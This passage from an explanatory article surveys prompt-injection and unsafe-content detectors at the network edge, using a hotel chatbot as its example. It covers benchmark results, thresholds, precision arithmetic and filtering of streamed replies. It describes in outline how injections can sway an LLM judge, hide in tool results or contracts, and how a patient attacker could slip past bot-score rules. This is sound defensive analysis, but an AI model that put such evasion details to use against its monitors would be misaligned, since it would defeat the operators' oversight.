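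Judges misclassify requests in unusual formats. In tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 81% of harmless requests rewritten in encodings such as Base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. A more basic weakness is that the judge is itself a language model, so an injection can act on it as well as on the assistant. Gakh and Bahsi showed that an injection could change the verdict of Rebuff's judge with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They attributed this to how Rebuff inserted the user's text into the judge's instructions, which a stronger model did not fix.

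### How Cloudflare combines the detectors

Cloudflare runs its detectors in parallel, according to an August 2025 post by the company. When a request arrives, a small program on Cloudflare's network sends it to separate modules, one for personal data, one for unsafe topics, and others as Cloudflare adds them.

Suppose the module for personal data takes 20 milliseconds, the one for injections 60 and the one for unsafe topics 150. If they ran one after another, the guest would wait 230 milliseconds. If they run at the same time, the guest waits only as long as the slowest module takes, which is 150 milliseconds. The firewall has to wait for all three results because a customer's rule may need them all, so making the personal-data module twice as fast would not shorten the guest's wait.

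A new module adds no delay if it is always faster than the slowest existing one. In practice, response times vary, so each added module raises the chance that at least one will be slow. If three modules are each slow on 1% of requests, independently of one another, about 3% of requests will meet at least one slow module. Cloudflare's two-second limit caps the delay. Running modules in parallel also doesn't reduce the total amount of computing or its cost.

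The unsafe-topics module uses Llama Guard 3, which Cloudflare calls "a rather large model". Cloudflare runs it on graphics processors in its own network and adds copies as traffic grows. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), by the makers of a rival guard, reports a median time of 63 milliseconds for the eight-billion-parameter version and 20 milliseconds for the one-billion-parameter version. Cloudflare doesn't specify in its post which version it uses, and times on its network may differ.

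Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* lists fourteen categories, including violent crimes, defamation, hate, elections and specialised advice. A hotel would have to choose among them carefully, because a rule that blocks every unsafe category might block a guest who asks for medical advice, such as whether the sauna is safe with her blood pressure tablets. Cloudflare also warns that Llama Guard's training data ends at a fixed date, so the model may lack information about the people or events involved in topics like elections.

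Customers can add topics of their own. Cloudflare gives the example of a retailer that wants to know when shoppers ask about competitors' products. The customer describes the topic, and a zero-shot classifier, which needs no training examples of that topic, estimates how well the prompt fits the description. Like the injection score, this relevance score runs from 1 to 99, and lower numbers mean a closer match, so a rule meant to block a topic needs to block low scores, not high ones.

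Each result, along with an estimate of the prompt's length in tokens, becomes a named field that rules can combine with others. The hotel could block the limerick request for its low injection score and ignore the phone number, because guests often have good reasons to give one. Cloudflare's post includes one rule that logs prompts about hate or sexual content and another that blocks anything unsafe.

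Neither that post nor the field documentation gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for any of these modules. The nearest independent evidence is a test of Llama Guard 3 itself. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* found that the eight-billion-parameter version missed 43% of unsafe texts and flagged 2% of safe ones on one of the paper's test sets. A competitor ran that test, and it did not cover Cloudflare's injection score, which comes from a separate detector.

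### What happened when researchers compared detectors

Gakh and Bahsi kept only attacks that had worked against an assistant they built on GPT-3.5. The table shows results in percent, first for some of the single detectors, each at one cut-off, and then for the three complete tools.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil's pattern rules | 24.8 | 0.0 |
| Vigil's search for similar attacks | 85.9 | 1.0 |
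| Vigil's classifier | 98.6 | 5.0 |
| Rebuff's judge, with GPT-4o | 86.8 | 2.1 |
| LLM Guard, complete | 99.9 | 12.7 |
| Rebuff, complete | 98.1 | 3.4 |
| Vigil, complete | 83.8 | 0.0 |

LLM Guard and Vigil use the same classifier. LLM Guard has a lower built-in cut-off and relies on the classifier alone, so it catches nearly every attack but also flags one in eight harmless prompts. Vigil raises an alarm only if the classifier and a search for similar stored attacks both flag the prompt, or if another check, such as a pattern rule, fires. This removes the false alarms but loses the classifier's main strength, which is recognising attacks unlike any in the store. Rebuff raises an alarm if any of its checks fires. Its figures are for a version that Gakh and Bahsi repaired. Among other things, they fixed a check on the assistant's replies that caught almost nothing as supplied.

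All the attacks in this study had the same goal, and the researchers tuned several cut-offs on the test prompts, so the results probably overstate how well detection works. The study explains well why a single summary score can mislead. With eleven attacks for every harmless prompt, a detector that flagged everything would score 95.6% on F1, a common measure of accuracy.

*BELLS-O* is broader and includes commercial services. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, though not Cloudflare, Akamai or Fastly. None of its authors works for a guardrail vendor. The paper tests each system separately on openly harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks caught, then the percentage of harmless prompts flagged.

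| System | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, default settings | 89.6 / 20.3 | 95.3 / 81.9 | 95.6 / 14.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1 / 2.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Microsoft's Azure text analysis | 52.9 / 1.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4 / 2.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 94.9 / 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
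| PIGuard | not tested | 72.7 / 58.5 | 92.1 / 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | 93.5 / 0.3 | 88.2 / 14.7 | 69.2 / 2.6 |

The test of harmful requests used 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, which anyone can download, did clearly better than the commercial services. Microsoft's overall result comes from a single run and averages over very uneven performance. Its service caught 90% of hate speech but only 7% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The way the test was built can also inflate an average. A small Mistral model first scored about 97%, but a related Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the score fell to 94%.

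The specialised detectors' very high false-alarm rates on jailbreaks depend heavily on what counts as harmless. Waibl and colleagues wrapped innocent requests in jailbreak packaging, such as an elaborate role-play, and counted any alarm as a mistake. A hotel might be happy to block someone who asks about breakfast in that way. One of the three collections of harmless prompts also consisted of 836 variations on a single sentence. The jailbreak packaging doesn't explain Lakera's false alarms in the first column, where the service flagged a fifth of ordinary requests.

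According to *Gate AI* (2026), which comes from a competing vendor, Lakera advertises a false positive rate as low as 0.1–0.2%. Lakera measured this in an internal test, with the detector tuned for each customer. Tuning may well help a great deal, but buyers can't check the figure, and in *BELLS-O* the false positive rate with default settings was about a hundred times higher.

The general models did worse on injections partly because they were instructed to decide whether a prompt was harmful, and an injection that demands a pirate limerick isn't. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that instructions about injection might narrow the gap. The result illustrates how a product can miss injections when it treats them as the same thing as forbidden topics.

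Scores also change sharply with the test set. LLM Guard, which caught 99.9% of Gakh and Bahsi's attacks, caught 85.4% of the injections in one of the *BELLS-O* collections and 40.3% in the other. To find out why, Liu ran fifteen detectors on material from AI agents. He replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without a language model, so he knew the results were harmless. He then planted attacks in them. For comparison, he used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with hidden instructions.

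With the cut-off set so that 1% of harmless texts caused an alarm, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. It did so much better on BIPIA because its training data contained 1,116 complete examples from that benchmark. The training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in the second agent benchmark, but only as short prompts. When those instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught them about as often as instructions that were not in its training data (52.1% against 55.8%). Detection depended on whether the whole text resembled the training texts.

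The classifier shared by LLM Guard and Vigil also flagged many harmless tool results at its default cut-off, 30.1% in AgentDojo and 66.9% in the other agent benchmark, although it had flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent data, caught 82.2% and 100% of the attacks in the two agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. Liu tested only fixed attacks and notes that an attacker who targets a particular detector would do better.

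Detectors were even less reliable on contracts. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) planted instructions in legal documents and tested eleven detectors. Some flagged nearly every contract and others almost none, and no detector beat a simple list of patterns on every measure. A detector's score for a contract containing an attack depended strongly on its score for the same contract without the attack. Contracts are full of instructions, including instructions to disregard other clauses, so a detector could easily react to the legal language instead of the attack.

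None of these studies measured how well a detector handles a hotel's chat messages, which are neither contracts nor tool results. To find out, the hotel would have to label a sample of its own traffic. Cloudflare's logs, as the company described them in August 2025, contain the verdicts but not the prompts. This protects guests' privacy, but staff can't check the verdicts from the logs alone. If the rules only log and never block, every message still reaches the hotel's server, and staff can compare the verdicts with what the guests wrote.

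## Choosing the threshold

A score has no effect until the customer writes a rule with a threshold, the score at which the firewall acts. Moving the threshold changes how many attacks get through and how many ordinary users the firewall blocks.

Low scores on Cloudflare's scale mean high risk, so a rule has to block scores below the threshold. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* offers three thresholds and describes scores of 1–19 as a high likelihood of injection, 20–49 as moderate and 50–99 as low.

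| The rule blocks scores | Cloudflare's name for it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| below 50 | Strict | Stops more attacks, but also more legitimate prompts |
| below 30 | Moderate | A "good balance for most applications" |
| below 20 | Conservative | Stops only clear attacks and may miss subtler ones |

Suppose the demand for a pirate limerick scores 8, the question about dogs scores 92, and a guest's message, "ignore my previous message, I meant Porto", scores 35. All three thresholds block the limerick request and allow the question about dogs, but only the strict one blocks the Porto message. If the Porto message also scored 8, no threshold could separate it from the limerick request. Cloudflare gives no detection rate or false positive rate for any of the three settings, so the hotel has to test for itself whether 30 is a good balance.

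According to Cloudflare's reference page for *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a score of 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request. A rule that blocks scores below 30 lets unscored requests through, just as it does the safest prompts. The hotel could add a rule that logs every request to the assistant's address with a score of 100.

### Three rates and a worked example

Three numbers describe how a detector performs at a given threshold:

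- Detection rate = attacks flagged / all attacks
- False positive rate = harmless prompts flagged / all harmless prompts
- Precision = attacks flagged / all prompts flagged

Precision is the chance that a flagged prompt is an attack. Unlike the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*, it depends on *p*, the share of prompts that are attacks. It equals *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If a large hotel chain's assistant receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 1 in 1,000 is an attack, it receives 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless prompts a day. In this hypothetical example, the detector performs as follows at two thresholds.

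| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (assumed) | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate (assumed) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 41% |

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts raises about eleven false alarms for every real one. At a million prompts a day, staff who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need about 91 hours a day to review them all. A tighter threshold could reduce that to about 14 hours. False alarms also affect legitimate users. With a 1% false positive rate, a user who sends five harmless messages has about a 5% chance of being blocked at least once, if the errors are independent.

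The looser threshold catches 200 more attacks but also flags 8,991 more harmless prompts, about 45 for each extra attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the assistant can do, as does the choice between failing open and failing closed.

Precision depends heavily on the assumed share of attacks. With 1 attack in 100 prompts, precision at the looser threshold rises to about 48%, and with 1 in 10,000 it falls below 1%. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) did the same calculation for two classifiers they had trained. Precision was 89% and 81% when 1 prompt in 10 was an attack, but 7% and 4% at 1 in 1,000, a rate they consider realistic.

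### PromptShield

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark and a detector built around this problem. They argue that a detector is deployable only if its false positive rate is extremely low, because harmless traffic far outweighs attacks. They therefore fix the false positive rate first, at 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% or 0.05%, find the threshold that produces it, and measure how many attacks the detector catches.

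Their case study is Meta's original Prompt Guard. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts. Lowering the false positive rate to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which reduced detection to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at a 1% false positive rate on its own data.

The benchmark's harmless texts are either conversation, taken from collections of chatbot requests, or application prompts, which join a developer's instruction to some input, such as an article to summarise. All the attacks are in application prompts. Most come from four templates, which add a new instruction to the input, first tell the model to disregard its task, pretend that the task is already finished, or combine these methods. Others come from a public hacking competition and an earlier research framework. In a check on 200 of these attacks, between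 43% and 59% worked on GPT-4o and three other models.

Jacob and colleagues trained their detector on 20,000 texts and tested it on about 24,000 from different collections. They used different linking phrases in the two sets so that the detector could not succeed by memorising them. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught at each false positive rate.

| Detector | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
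|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 12.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| InjecGuard | 20.4 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Fmops | 13.0 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2 | 40.5 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8 | 87.8 | 65.3 | 47.5 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the large PromptShield model detects 65.3% of attacks, far more than the other models and close to the 70% assumed for the tighter threshold above. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is an attack, its precision would be about 40%, compared with about 9% for Prompt Guard.

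The results also show why the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary score, is a poor guide. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless texts across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard only 0.765, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Prompt Guard was ahead at 0.1%, so Jacob and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that InjecGuard is better at low false positive rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also distinguishes ranking prompts from deciding which to block.

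Size explains part of PromptShield's lead. The smallest version, with 61 million parameters, caught 7.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Larger versions did not always catch more, though. A version with 223 million parameters caught 70.7%, while one with 751 million caught 55.6%. The amount of training data also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter model caught 62.0% when trained on 1,000 texts instead of 20,000.

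Results will probably be worse in practice, for several reasons. Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, and they write that they should have used separate data. Even if all 24,000 test texts had been harmless, a rate of 0.05% would be only 12 false alarms, so a few unusual texts could change the last column a lot. Jacob and colleagues also left out attacks that an algorithm has optimised against a model.

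The biggest difficulty for an edge firewall is that Jacob and colleagues count all conversation as harmless, arguing that people talking directly to a chatbot have no reason to attack themselves. They expect the detector to read the developer's instruction and the input together. An edge filter sees only the user's message, which looks like the ordinary conversation that PromptShield has learned to pass. The method of choosing thresholds transfers well to the edge, but the detection rates may not.

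### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Some harmless prompts are more likely than others to cause false alarms. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the term "over-defense" for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". One of its examples is a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code.

The NotInject test set measures how often a detector wrongly flags harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. To build it, researchers compared how often each word appears in collections of attacks and of ordinary prompts, and kept words that rank much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining 113 words to write 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and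 a third with three. People checked the sentences.

The table shows the percentage of NotInject sentences each detector correctly passed, and the percentage of attacks it caught in two other collections.

| Detector | Harmless sentences passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.9 | 97.1 |
| Fmops | 5.6 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6 | 48.6 |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7 | 28.3 |
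| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard | 87.3 | 77.4 |

Li and Liu's comparison of ProtectAI's 56.6% with random guessing at 50% doesn't mean much, because every sentence in the set is harmless. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%, and Llama Guard 3 comes close to never raising one. The two columns therefore need to be read together.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own classifier. After a first round of training, they ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before.

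This is a clever way to find the biased words, but the improvement is probably overstated because the same model wrote both the extra training sentences and the test sentences. It was given the same kind of instruction for both, with the same mix of one, two or three trigger words. InjecGuard still flagged about 14% of the harmless prompts in two other collections. Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may understate the problem in fields such as healthcare and finance.

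Shire and Kim found evidence that adding harmless examples to a classifier's training may not reduce false alarms on harmless prompts from other sources. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. They then tested it on harmless prompts about security, system instructions and similar subjects, and it flagged 48.1% of those written for the test and 31.4% of those taken from public collections. After they added 419 harmless examples to its training, it flagged 0.1% of the prompts written for the test but still flagged 31.0% of the public ones.

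Changing the threshold did not solve this either. About a third of the security-related prompts had attack scores above 0.9, well within the range of real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, but none that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher brought the false positive rate on the public prompts below about 23%. These prompts are a stress test, and a hotel's guests rarely discuss system instructions. But guests do ask to cancel bookings and to disregard earlier messages, and a software company's help desk would see questions much like Shire and Kim's every day.

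In the same study, Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times, changing only the random starting point. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, though overall accuracy hardly changed. A vendor that retrains its detector could therefore change what a customer's rule blocks, even if the customer's threshold stays the same, unless the vendor adjusts the new scores to match the old scale.

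### What has improved

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the InjecGuard work, published under a new name. Mozilla.ai's documentation page, *InjecGuard*, describes PIGuard as the maintained successor, but Liu found that the two gave identical scores on every text he tried.

Other detectors showed clearer progress. Liu also ran his fifteen detectors on about 7,500 passages from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages, none of which contained an attack. At default thresholds, PIGuard flagged 9.4% of the passages and the original Prompt Guard 5.8%, while the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.1%. Newer detectors weren't always better, though, as Prismor, from 2026, flagged 57.7%.

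Prompt Guard 2 also catches more attacks in some settings. With false positives held at 1%, it caught 69.4% of the attacks in AgentDojo's tool results, compared with 9.5% for the original. But on BIPIA, detection fell from 36.0% to 10.4%. In Shire and Kim's test, it caught only 36.9% of ordinary injections at its default setting, so it may produce few false alarms partly because it flags few inputs overall.

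Detectors built for one kind of text can do very well on it. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a small detector for web pages reached an F1 score of 98.29 on pages in their original code, higher than any general model tested. Its false positive rate still ranged from 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on how the page was presented. At the assumed rate of 1 attack in 1,000, most of its alarms would be false.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, address the reliance on trigger words more directly. Their guard model compares how easily the whole text can be reconstructed when it is assumed to be safe and when it is assumed to be unsafe, so a single phrase has less influence. They report less over-defence than in conventional guards. However, the model is designed to detect harmful content rather than injections.

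### Logging before blocking

Because published rates transfer so poorly, the hotel has to set its threshold using its own traffic. Cloudflare recommends starting with a rule that only logs prompts, for example those scoring below 40. Staff then review the log. If it contains legitimate prompts, they lower the threshold to about 25, and if attacks are getting through, they raise it to about 50. Once they are confident, they switch the rule to blocking. Cloudflare now offers payload logging, which lets staff read the prompts next to their scores.

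This is sensible and doesn't disrupt guests, but it stops no attacks while it lasts. The log also shows false alarms but not missed attacks. An attack that scored 70, for example, doesn't match a rule for scores below 40, so staff will find it only if they also read a sample of the unmatched prompts.

Measuring a low false positive rate takes a fairly large sample. If staff check 3,000 randomly chosen harmless prompts and the rule has flagged none of them, they can be about 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. With 300 prompts, they could only be that confident that the rate is below 1%. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is an attack, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three attacks, which is too few to estimate the detection rate. To estimate it, the hotel would have to send its own test attacks.

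### A challenge instead of a block

For prompts in the middle of the scale, Cloudflare suggests a "managed challenge", which checks whether the visitor is probably a person using a real browser. In its example, anyone whose prompt scores below 40 gets the challenge. The hotel could block scores below 20 and challenge those from 20 to 39, so the guest who meant Porto would face a short check instead of being blocked.

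A challenge makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. It checks whether a person or a script sent the message, which doesn't settle whether the message is an attack. A script may fail, but a person typing an injection by hand will normally pass, and the prompt then goes on to the model. The chat window may also need extra work to display the challenge, because it sends messages in the background.

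### Combining the score with other signals

Cloudflare also recommends combining the injection score with other fields. One of its rules blocks a prompt only if the injection score is below 30 and the bot score is below 20. The bot score estimates whether the sender is automated. As with the injection score, a low number is suspicious.

The looser threshold in the worked example produced 900 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. If 60% of the flagged attacks but only 5% of the flagged harmless prompts come from likely bots, the combined rule blocks 540 attacks and about 500 harmless prompts. Precision rises from 8% to about 52%, but the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 54%.

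The combined rule systematically misses attacks by people whose traffic looks ordinary. Suppose a man wants the assistant to reveal its developer's instructions. He uses an ordinary browser on his home connection, his address has no history of abuse, and he types two or three messages a day. His bot score indicates a human, so the rule never blocks him, even if his prompt has an injection score of 1. He also passes reputation checks and any challenge, and stays under any reasonable request limit. After each refusal, he can reword his message and try again.

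The hotel should therefore keep a rule based on the injection score alone and add the combined rule to it. If one rule blocks every score below 20 and another blocks likely bots below 30, the patient attacker still has to get past the first. But he faces only the more lenient threshold of 20, because sender signals justify stricter treatment only for senders who already look suspicious. These signals can also count against innocent people. Guests on a hotel's Wi-Fi may share one internet address, so one guest's misbehaviour could affect the reputation of everyone in the building.

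Another of Cloudflare's example rules blocks prompts that score below 40 and contain personal data. Cloudflare describes this combination as a sign that someone is trying to extract such data. The rule misses anyone who asks for another guest's data without including personal data in the prompt, and it could block a guest who leaves her own phone number in an oddly worded message.

Cloudflare's rules can also apply to a single URL on the site, whoever the sender is. The hotel could block prompts that score below 50 at the assistant that issues refunds and below 20 at the one that answers questions about dogs. The patient attacker would then face the stricter threshold where he could do the most damage, although a prompt that scored 60 would still get through.

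## Checking a reply while it streams

Some attacks get past the prompt filter at any threshold, and an instruction hidden in a guest review may never pass through that filter. The reply is then the last place to catch the result. If the hotel's assistant starts to recite another guest's phone number, a reply filter can stop it without identifying the prompt that caused it.

Streamed replies are harder to check than prompts because the firewall has the whole prompt before it decides, but receives the reply in pieces. A sentence can seem harmless halfway through and become harmful by the end, yet if the firewall holds text back to check it, the guest will notice the pause. The firewall also can't take back what it has sent. The chat window could delete the phone number from the screen, but the guest may already have read it, and a script reading the stream would have saved it.

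### Three ways to handle the stream

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma for detectors that need a complete reply. The service can show the text immediately and withdraw it later, which lets users see harmful content before it is removed, or hold the text until the check finishes, which makes users wait. A compromise is to check and release the reply in batches.

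The table compares the three designs for a 500-token reply written at 50 tokens a second, assuming each check takes 80 milliseconds. The second and third designs use batches of five tokens.

| Design | First words reach the guest after | Unsafe text that reaches the guest before the filter reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the whole reply | about 10 seconds | None |
| Release checked batches | 0.18 seconds | Parts that looked harmless in earlier batches |
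| Send first, cut off later | 0.02 seconds | The unsafe batch and up to four more tokens |

Zuplo documents the first design in one of its integrations with Akamai. The gateway holds each finished reply until Akamai's detector has checked it, and blocks a denied reply the same way as a denied request. This suits short answers and replies meant for another program, which often can't use a partial reply. But a guest who looks at an empty chat window for ten seconds may well leave.

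For the third design, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) gives the ratio of the time the guard (the model that checks the text) needs for a decision to the time the main model needs for a token. If the ratio is below 1, the guard can stop the next token. Between 1 and 2, about one extra token gets out, and at higher ratios proportionally more do. At 50 tokens a second, a token takes 20 milliseconds, so an 80-millisecond check has a ratio of 4 and lets out about three tokens after the one that triggered the alarm. Three tokens could complete a phone number, but they hardly matter if the danger is a long set of instructions.

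Faults in the software around the classifier can let far more text through. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an error in a test deployment at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 2.6 seconds of text.

### Five events at a time

Zuplo's integration for streamed replies uses the second design. By default, the gateway collects five stream events, sends them to Akamai, and withholds them from the user until they pass the check. Operators can change the number of events or add a timer that also triggers checks, which could help when a model is slow to fill a batch. The model provider decides how much text each event contains, so five events may contain five tokens or considerably more.

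If Akamai denies a later batch, the gateway ends the stream with a content-filter stop, a signal that a filter cut the reply short. It can't return an error code as it would for a complete reply, because a web response begins with its status code and the gateway has already sent one indicating success. The guest keeps the batches that passed. The hotel's developers should make the chat window show a short explanation when it receives this signal. Otherwise, the answer may break off mid-sentence without explanation.

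Zuplo acknowledges that the buffering and the network call add delay. Operators can switch off the inspection of streamed replies to reduce the delay, but then only the prompts in those conversations would be checked.

### How far the checks fall behind

When the gateway runs one check at a time, the delay stays small only if each check finishes before the next batch is full. At the same assumed rate of 50 tokens a second, with one token per event, a batch of five events fills in 100 milliseconds.

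| Batch | Full at | Released with 80 ms checks | Released with 150 ms checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 s | 0.18 s | 0.25 s |
| 2 | 0.20 s | 0.28 s | 0.40 s |
| 3 | 0.30 s | 0.38 s | 0.55 s |
| 100 | 10.00 s | 10.08 s | 15.10 s |

If each check takes 80 milliseconds, every batch arrives 80 milliseconds late and the delay doesn't grow. If each check takes 150 milliseconds, the second batch fills before the first check ends and has to wait. The stream then falls another 50 milliseconds behind with each batch, and is about 5 seconds late by the end of a 500-token reply.

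A person may not mind this delay much, because the text still appears at about 33 tokens a second, faster than most people read. *Predict, Don't React* describes the same effect, with buffered text coming out at roughly the guard's speed when the model is faster. A program that needs the complete answer would have to wait the extra 5 seconds.

The simplest remedy is a larger batch. The delay stops growing if each batch holds at least as many tokens as the model writes during one check. At 50 tokens per second, the model writes 7.5 tokens during a 150-millisecond check, so a batch of eight is enough. The first words then appear after 0.31 seconds instead of 0.25. The gateway could also start checking each batch as soon as it is full, without waiting for the previous check to finish. Every batch would then be 150 milliseconds late, as long as the detection service accepts several calls at once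 and the gateway releases the batches in order.

Real checks vary in how long they take. If a check that normally takes 80 milliseconds takes 500, the stream falls about 0.4 seconds further behind. Each later check recovers 20 milliseconds, so the stream needs about two seconds to catch up.

Checking in batches of five tokens also means 100 checks for a 500-token reply. Zuplo doesn't specify whether each check covers only the new batch or the whole reply so far. A detector that sees only five tokens has very little to judge. If the gateway sends the whole reply so far each time, the detector processes 5 + 10 + … + 500 = 25,250 tokens, about fifty times the length of the reply, unless it can reuse its earlier work.

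*SentGuard* (2026) checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next one, and sends out only checked sentences. *SentGuard* argues that checking single tokens leads to frequent guard calls and unstable verdicts, because a sentence fragment has little meaning. At the assumed speed, a 20-token sentence takes 0.4 seconds to write, which seems a reasonable wait for a more reliable verdict.

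### Holding back the last few words

Checking a reply in batches can miss sensitive text that is split between them. If the other guest's phone number takes up eight tokens, it can't fit in a batch of five, and the first few digits may pass as a price or a room number. A detector that receives only the new batch may never get the complete number. One that receives the whole reply so far will eventually recognise it, but by then the first part has reached the guest.

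The firewall can avoid this by keeping some text in a hold-back buffer even after the text has passed a check. A buffer with ten extra tokens would still hold the start of an eight-token number when the end arrived. At 50 tokens a second, this adds a constant delay of 0.2 seconds.

Buffering works well for card numbers and phone numbers because their maximum length is known. Dangerous advice has no maximum length, so the buffer must hold enough tokens for the detector to tell that the reply is becoming dangerous, and that number varies by detector.

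### Detectors that judge every token

A detector trained on complete replies does badly on unfinished ones. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained detectors of three sizes on complete replies, then had them judge each reply again after every new token. They compared these with the Streaming Content Monitor, their own detector trained for partial text. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for harmless and harmful replies, in percent.

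| Parameters | Ordinary detector, complete reply | Ordinary detector, partial reply | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

Most of the drop came from false alarms. On partial text, the largest ordinary detector still caught 98.4% of the harmful replies, but it also stopped 36.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 2.3% for the largest monitor.

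False alarms are a particular problem for these detectors because they can make one at every token. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 harmless token in 10,000 and its errors were independent, it would cut off about 5% of harmless 500-token replies. Li and colleagues therefore let the operator choose how many tokens, *k*, the monitor must flag before it stops a reply. As *k* increased towards 10, precision on harmful replies rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low *k* for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where false alarms annoy people more.

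Training such a detector requires token-level labels, and people rarely agree on the exact word at which a text becomes harmful. Li and colleagues had a language model label the sentences of about 29,000 replies, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. During training, a second component classified the whole reply, and a penalty applied if the reply was classified as harmful but none of its tokens were. The penalty was meant to teach the detector to anticipate the rest of the text. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter version's score fell from 97.91 to 92.53.

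On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply to detect it. Harmful replies in the data averaged about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. If the service sent text immediately, the user could have read all of those words before the monitor detected the reply.

### Qwen3Guard

The best-known open detector of this kind is Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one version that judges complete texts and another for streams. The streaming version processes the prompt first and then each token of the reply as it arrives. Two small classifiers on top of the language model, one for prompts and one for replies, label the text safe, controversial or unsafe. The streaming version reuses its earlier computations, so its total work grows roughly in proportion to the length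 of the reply.

To find the token where a reply becomes unsafe, Zhao and colleagues cut each unsafe training reply at every token and had several language models continue it. A cut was a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Because some models write harmful continuations regardless of the opening, a larger model also had to judge the text up to the cut as unsafe, without guessing what came next. The first token that met both conditions marked the start of the unsafe content, and every token after it got the same label.

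In use, the guard raises an alarm only if it flags two tokens in a row. This prevents a single mistaken flag from triggering one, but delays detection by one token.

On seven English test sets of replies, the streaming versions' average F1 scores were between 1.9 and 2.8 points lower than those of the complete-text versions, a small loss for a detector that works on unfinished text. Both versions' averages are somewhat inflated because, for each test set, Zhao and colleagues counted controversial replies as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score.

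They also measured timing on 813 unsafe replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In almost 86% of cases, the guard's first alarm fell within that sentence, though it could still come after the sentence's worst word. Another 569 samples included the reasoning that some models write before they answer. These were harder, and the guard detected 66.8% of them within the first 128 tokens.

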